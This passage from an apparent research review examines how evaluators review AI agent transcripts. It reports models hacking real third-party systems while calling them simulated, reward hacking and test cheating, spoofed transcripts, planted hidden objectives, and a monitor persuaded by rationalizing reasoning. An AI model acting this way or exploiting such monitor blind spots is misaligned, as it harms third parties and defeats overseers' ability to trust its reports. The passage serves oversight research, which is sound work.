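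For Mythos 5, researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to its most harmful plan and reran it from there. When they added signs that the target was a real system, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. With or without those signs, it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. It stopped following its original route only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

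In a separate test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of actions, described it as part of the simulation after 72%, and did not address the question after 27%. The two results are not fully comparable, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But when the original model did address the question, it almost always reached the convenient conclusion that the evidence was simulated.

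The result for the internal research model is the most useful warning for transcript reviewers. Anyone reading the transcript could see the model's decision to stop, but that outcome was probably lucky. A transcript shows only one of many ways a run could have gone, so good behaviour at a critical moment shows that the model can behave well but not that it usually does.

For Opus 4.7, the tests separated two explanations that looked the same in the transcript. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns. Adding a registration record that showed an established business left the rate at 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages and data without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model seems to have assumed that it had permission, and it questioned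 this in only 1.5% of reruns.

Researchers also paused the transcripts and questioned the models, which a review tool could easily let reviewers do. The answers depended heavily on the question. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. When asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not cover them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read. A reviewer who asks one question and reports the answer may therefore be recording the effect of the wording.

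None of these methods is conclusive. The altered transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original environments, and a model that picks up a run halfway through may continue harmful behaviour because the run already contains it. Language models graded most of the results, and staff could not check every grade. Tools for inspecting the models' internal activity gave only weak hints. Anthropic says it still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. It also says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The firmest conclusion is that the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation did not adequately explain what they did.

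As in the AISI case from the first section, both the test environment and the model's conduct were at fault. The July report partly acknowledged this by saying that Mythos 5's efforts fell short of ideal behaviour, but it mostly blamed the environment. Even a review form with separate fields for the two causes would not have helped the reviewers decide how much weight to give the model's own explanation.

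### A monitor that the reasoning persuaded

Anthropic's automated monitor made much the same mistake as the July reviewers. Anthropic uses it to check agents' transcripts after the fact, and tested whether it would have caught the incidents. The monitor consists of a scanner based on Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter, and is mainly meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness.

On the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

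This is the reverse of the *Terminal Wrench* result, where hiding the reasoning made a judge miss more hacks. The two results are compatible because reasoning helps a monitor when the model admits what it is doing, and hurts when the model rationalizes it. The internal research model's run is an example of the first case. The monitor would have flagged that run, but probably only because the model eventually noticed and described the harm. The monitor did not flag the messages, tool calls or results themselves.

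An evaluator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and send a transcript to a person if either version raises a flag. This would have caught all three main incidents, but it might also produce many more false alarms. Anthropic does not report how often the version without reasoning flags legitimate exercises, and nearly every command in a hacking exercise looks like an attack. Another Anthropic classifier, meant to block hacking, flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the internet. Such a high rate helps identify bad runs only if good runs get far fewer flags.

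For human readers, the equivalent would be a transcript viewer that shows commands and results first and reveals the reasoning after the reviewer has written down what the agent appears to be doing. Nobody has tested such a viewer, but it might have helped in July, because a reader who saw only the actions would have had to explain why a practice exercise required them before reading the model's own explanation.

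People can also wrongly overrule a correct monitor, which is the opposite of automation bias. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training environments that reward cheating, and people decide what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that these reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and that the flawed environments had stayed in training for longer than they should have. New environments were arriving faster than staff could vet them, so workload may have contributed. Anthropic has not said how many correct flags reviewers dismissed. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

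### What METR has added

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, initially for eight weeks. With that access, METR could check the parts of the review that readers currently have to take on trust, such as which records the wide scan covered.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a much lighter exercise based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August. The reviewers did not work from the transcripts, so they cannot confirm what the scans found or missed. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

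METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations, and reported at the end of August that this initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first scan missed an entire set of relevant runs, which is a reason to treat any first scan as provisional.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Reviewers would struggle to spot a problem spread across that many agents in a viewer that displays one run at a time. If the spoofed transcripts gave a false record of what the agents had done, no way of displaying them would have revealed it. Reviewers would have needed records that the agents could not alter, such as network logs kept elsewhere.

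### Audits in which somebody knew the answer

Nobody can calculate what share of the faults an incident review found, because the total number of faults is unknown. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The training material included invented documents describing these flaws. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model would add chocolate where it did not belong. A reader of a single conversation would probably have seen only an odd recipe.

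Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

| Teams | What they could see | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's answers, its internal workings and its training data | All three |
| One team | The model's answers only | No |

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders, as in the Diplomacy study. Access to the training data helped a great deal, because some of the documents described the flaws outright. Transcript reviewers working with a finished model usually have nothing comparable, so their situation is closer to that of the team that failed.

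Four teams are too few to establish that access determined which ones succeeded. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, such as skill or luck, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access. The audit shows that skilled people can uncover a model's hidden objective, but it cannot provide a detection rate or show which tools mattered most.

*AuditBench* (2026) has many more cases but replaces the human teams with an AI investigator. It trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. *AuditBench* compared how often the investigator identified the hidden behaviour when given different sets of tools.

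Some tools that surfaced good evidence when tested alone did not make the investigator more successful. *AuditBench* calls this a tool-to-agent gap. The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that examined only the model's behaviour. This is consistent with the result from the four teams, since the human teams' extra access included the training data as well as the model's internals.

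The investigator also had more success with models that had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents than with models that had learned it from demonstrations. A tool's success rate on one kind of planted fault may therefore not predict its performance on another. This caution applies to the hidden-objective audit, which used a model trained partly on invented documents.

The tool-to-agent gap is the result from these audits that bears most closely on review interfaces. An investigator has to choose the tool, pick out the relevant part of its output and connect it with a possible fault, and can lose good evidence at each step. The investigator in these audits was a language model that could keep asking its subject new questions, whereas a transcript reviewer is a person with a fixed record, so the gap may well be larger or smaller for reviewers. Even so, developers who measure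 only how much evidence their tool surfaces could easily overestimate how much it helps.

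## How flagged transcripts become published findings

After reviewers recognise a fault, someone still has to decide whether to report it and how to count it. Published evaluation reports are the most direct evidence of these decisions because they come from organisations that test AI systems as part of their work, but they seldom describe what the evaluators left out. To judge a published figure, a reader needs to know how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, what software flagged first, and whether anyone checked the rest. Most of the reports below omit at least one of these details.

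### What people read in AISI's study

The three methods AISI used in its October 2025 study of 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts covered very different shares of them. People first read a sample of failed runs from ten of the 71 tasks, though AISI does not say how many transcripts they read. Software then counted messages and tool calls in all the transcripts. Finally, GPT-4.1 searched a subset for statements such as a claim that the task could not be solved.

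The finding about refusals is the best supported because the counts covered every transcript. The model that kept refusing called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt.

The findings about models giving up on tasks are weaker. GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and did not see tool calls or hidden reasoning. AISI spot-checked GPT-4.1's positive and negative results, but acknowledged that statistical validation would have been better. Scanning 90 failed runs cost about £30 per scanner. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 runs would have cost about £2,100 per scanner, or somewhat less because successful runs tended to be shorter.

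People read only failed runs, so their reading could not have uncovered an agent that passed by cheating. AISI did confirm that every transcript had at least two agent messages, since a shorter one would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader. The date-library run would easily pass that check. Failed runs are a sensible place to look for refusals and broken tools, since AISI mainly wanted to know whether its scores could support claims about capability.

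### Confirmed successes and unconfirmed attempts

CAISI used a panel of models to search its evaluation records for cheating, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported. On Cybench, GPT-5 found solutions online in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, o3 read a newer version of the code in two cases, and o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem.

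CAISI also reports that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI mentions human confirmation only for the successes, so the figures for attempts may rest on the reviewing models' judgement alone. Putting both kinds of figure in one table could therefore mix two standards of evidence.

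CAISI does not say how many transcripts people read, and it describes no systematic check of those the panel did not flag. It warns that the panel may have missed cases and that its charts show what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. The Cybench counts are not comparable rates because the records came from earlier work, in which the number of attempts varied by model.

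### What later reports disclose

In its July 2026 study of cheating, AISI used a model to monitor the runs. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds, but the text does not give the share of cases the monitor missed. Cases that people find by hand are probably more conspicuous, so a test on them may overstate how much cheating a monitor catches. AISI also routinely reviews transcripts by hand, but the study does not say how many transcripts reviewers read or how they choose them.

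The size of that share matters for the headline rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rate is

true rate = detected rate × precision / recall

If every detection was correct but the monitor caught only 55% of cases, the true rate would be about 26%.

Differences in recall can also distort comparisons between models. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Suppose two models each cheat in 20% of runs, but a monitor can read only one model's reasoning. If it catches 80% of cases with the reasoning and 60% without it, the published rates would be 16% and 12%.

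Evaluators can more easily disclose how much they reviewed when the collection is small. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test that July. AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert analysis. But the review began only after network monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

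A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that experts read "hundreds of transcripts sampled by a variety of means", alongside extensive review by models. The summary of the assessment does not give how many of those transcripts were chosen at random and how many a model had flagged, so a reader can't use the number to estimate how common any behaviour was.

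Anthropic reviewed more transcripts, and less directly, for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on that model's system card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts using tools that summarise other summaries. If each of three rounds of summarising had a 70% chance of preserving the sign of a fault, about 34% of faults would be visible in the final summaries.

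| Report | What people read | How they chose it | What software did | Check on unflagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 study | A sample, size not given | Failed runs from ten tasks | Counted messages in all; GPT-4.1 scanned a subset | Spot checks, number not given |
| CAISI, 2025 | Every reported success; total not given | Flags from the panel | Three models scored transcripts | None described |
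| AISI, July 2026 study | Number not given | Not stated | One model monitored runs | Monitor tested on known cases; result not in the text |
| AISI, 2026 incident | Expert analysis, with scanning, across 122 runs | Every run | Scanned transcripts | The review covered every run |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Hundreds" | "A variety of means" | Extensive review by models | Not covered in the summary |

### The bias from checking only what was flagged

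When people verify only flagged transcripts, every fault they confirm is one the scanner caught, so the scanner's recall appears to be 100% however many faults it missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, so nobody discovers the cases the test missed.

Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts and people confirm 120 of the flagged transcripts, for a precision of 60%. An evaluator who stops there would naturally report that 1.2% of runs were faulty.

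Now suppose someone also reads a random 300 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and finds 3 faulty ones. The estimates become

missed faults ≈ 9,800 × 3/300 = 98

recall ≈ 120 / (120 + 98) = 55%

and the estimated share of faulty runs rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. Three faults are very few to base an estimate on, so the 95% interval for missed faults runs from roughly 20 to 280. Recall could be anywhere from 30% to 86%.

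Finding no faults in the sample would not rule out missed ones. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 98, were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 without a fault would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Random unflagged transcripts read | Faults found | Missed faults | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| 300 | 0 | Up to about 98 | 55% or more |
| 300 | 3 | 98 (20 to 280) | 55% (30% to 86%) |
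| 1,000 | 10 | 98 (47 to 179) | 55% (40% to 72%) |

The calculation assumes that people recognise every fault in the sample. If they recognise only half, the sample contains 6 faults rather than the 3 they found, so the scanner has missed about 196 faults instead of 98, and its recall is 38%. Readers tend to be less suspicious of transcripts they know are unflagged, so evaluators should shuffle flagged and unflagged transcripts into one queue and hide the flags.

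Checking only flagged transcripts also distorts the reported mix of faults. Suppose 12 of the 120 confirmed faults and 68 of the 98 missed faults are subtle, and the rest are blatant. The published report would describe 10% of faults as subtle when the true share is 37%. Evaluators who then improve the scanner using only the confirmed cases would make it better at finding blatant faults, most of which it already finds.

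### The case for reading flagged transcripts first

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* argues that spot checks may be too few to catch infrequent behaviour, and the worked example above supports this. The 200 flagged transcripts contain 120 faults, while a random 200 from the whole collection would contain about four.

This is a conclusive argument for using flags to find faults, but a random sample of unflagged transcripts helps estimate how many faults the scanner missed. The 300 unflagged transcripts took more reading than the 200 flagged ones and yielded only 3 faults, but they provided the only evidence that the scanner had missed nearly half of the faults. An evaluator can therefore spend most of the reading time on flagged transcripts and still set some aside for the sample. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 300 would take 50 hours, which is practical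 for a major evaluation but not for every test.

Random sampling also fails to measure extremely rare faults. Anthropic's July review found its six runs among 141,006. To show with 95% confidence that no more than ten others remained, staff would have had to read more than 36,000 random transcripts without finding another. Anthropic's later two-stage scan faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Planted faults are a more practical test, but only for the kinds of fault planted.

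### Checking a scanner against human labels

Evaluators can compare a scanner's labels with human labels on a group of transcripts called a validation set. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to include cases from every category in this set, along with uncertain and unflagged cases. They also recommend that raters not see the scanner's answers or know what result the researcher hopes for.

Oversampling uncertain cases helps improve a rubric, but the evaluator has to correct for it when estimating how many faults the scanner missed. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts were close to being flagged. An evaluator reads 150 of these and finds 6 faults, then reads 150 of the other 9,300 and finds none. Treating all 300 as one random sample would give an estimate of 196 missed faults. Estimating each group separately gives 20, though the other 9,300 transcripts could still contain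 up to about 180 more.

The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built shows how hard it is to report validation clearly. They name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attribute the 99% agreement to Sonnet 4. They advise validating a scanner again whenever its model changes, so readers need to know which model the figure describes. They also used disagreements in the validation set to widen the definition of indirect refusal, then tested the revised scanner on the same set. The second test can confirm that the change fixed the cases they had seen, but a fair estimate of performance on new transcripts would require newly labelled ones.

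### How the labelling form shapes the result

A labelling form determines which observations an evaluator can count. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the form that its panel of three models filled in. For each benchmark, the form listed known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category. The models could also mark that the cheating had directly led to success. They gave each label a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

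Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can also hide a fault that only one model noticed. Three ratings of 5 would pass the cut-off, while ratings of 10, 2 and 2 would average 4.7 and fail. The second case may be more interesting, since the model that gave the 10 may have connected two steps far apart in the transcript that the others did not. While developing the rubric, CAISI looked at cases where the models disagreed and used them to clarify vague rules. After the rubric is finished, evaluators could still send strong disagreements to a person for review.

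The form's "other" category is the most likely to capture an unfamiliar fault. Dubois and colleagues recommend it for that reason, and suggest requiring an explanation. It works only if the model or person filling in the form notices something odd. In one of its broad early checks, CAISI asked models to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. The agent in the date-library run copied the official fix exactly, so that check would not have flagged the run.

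Some behaviour falls between categories. CAISI found runs in which Opus 4 viewed later commits, including one that changed tests related to the bug the model was fixing, but none in which it viewed the official solution. CAISI therefore described these runs separately from successful cheating. If reviewers had only a yes-or-no box for "used future code", two careful reviewers could easily have given different answers.

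Severity ratings combine several judgements in one number. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner found that the model had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The partner called this borderline, and Anthropic rated its severity as low, partly because the model altered nothing outside the evaluation and did not try to hide its actions. The same flaw could in theory have let the model run arbitrary code. A form with separate fields for what the agent did, what harm followed and what could have followed would let readers who weigh these differently reach their own rating. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models using a scale tend to cluster their answers at certain values, often the extremes.

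The unit of counting can affect readers' impression of a finding as much as the category does. In the AISI incident, experts identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). A report could accurately describe the result as 19 actions, 8% of all runs, or 21% of one model's runs.

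Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). If each session contained 100 responses and no session had more than one case, almost 1% of sessions could have included a workaround. The figure counts only cases that the automated monitoring detected.

### Criteria that change during review

People often discover what they are looking for while they are labelling. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of developers checking language-model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed the criteria as they graded. They were reviewing much shorter texts than agent transcripts, but the later work by safety evaluators follows the same pattern.

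CAISI, for example, had told agents on CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about exploiting known software flaws, not to look up "any additional information" about the flaw. After reviewing transcripts, it decided that downloading the program's source code was reasonable because human researchers would do so. The same download that broke the old rule is allowed under the new one, which still forbids looking up detailed analyses of the flaw.

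Revising a rubric usually improves it but makes earlier labels unreliable. CAISI stores human labels for reuse, which saves work as long as the rubric's definitions stay the same. Suppose a reviewer labels 100 runs by model A, widens the definition of refusal, and then labels 100 runs by model B. If the wider definition adds six refusals per 100 runs, model B will look worse even if the two models behave identically. Reviewers can avoid this by mixing the models' runs, recording the rubric version used for each label, and relabelling earlier transcripts after a change.

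Anthropic reported that, while training Mythos 5.1, staff reading transcripts noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details. A full audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments either encouraged or allowed such cheating. Anthropic had tested environments for these flaws before using them, but with older and less capable models, and it had not rechecked the old environments after improving its tests.

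### What reaches the published text

Findings can also change between a detailed report and its summary. In AISI's full study, model B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Model B5 produced a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts and a policy warning in 31%. In AISI's summary, one agent refused in 10% of attempts and "another" triggered policy warnings in 30%. The summary appears to split B5's two results between two agents and omit B4's refusals, which the full study calls a serious fault. Readers can notice the mismatch only because AISI published both versions. AISI has since released Transect, an open-source tool intended partly to help evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript.

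Evaluators may also leave out faults they have recognised. Before publishing the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The model judged the draft accurate overall but had reservations about its omissions, including two further observations that staff had grouped with the sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that outside partners had made these observations and that it could not describe them without approval. It considered them less concerning than the published incident. The review is useful because it compared the text with internal records. However, the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and readers still cannot assess the two cases.

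Publishing transcripts lets outsiders check evaluation results. The SWE-bench project hosts records of the runs behind its leaderboard, and CAISI notes that this let others assess the effect of the version-history loophole after it was discovered. CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other evaluators had run the benchmark without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

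Where transcripts have to stay private, CAISI suggests publishing the review method instead. In the worked example, readers could estimate recall from one sentence saying that a scanner flagged 200 of 10,000 transcripts, people confirmed 120 of those, and they found 3 more in a random sample of 300 from the rest.
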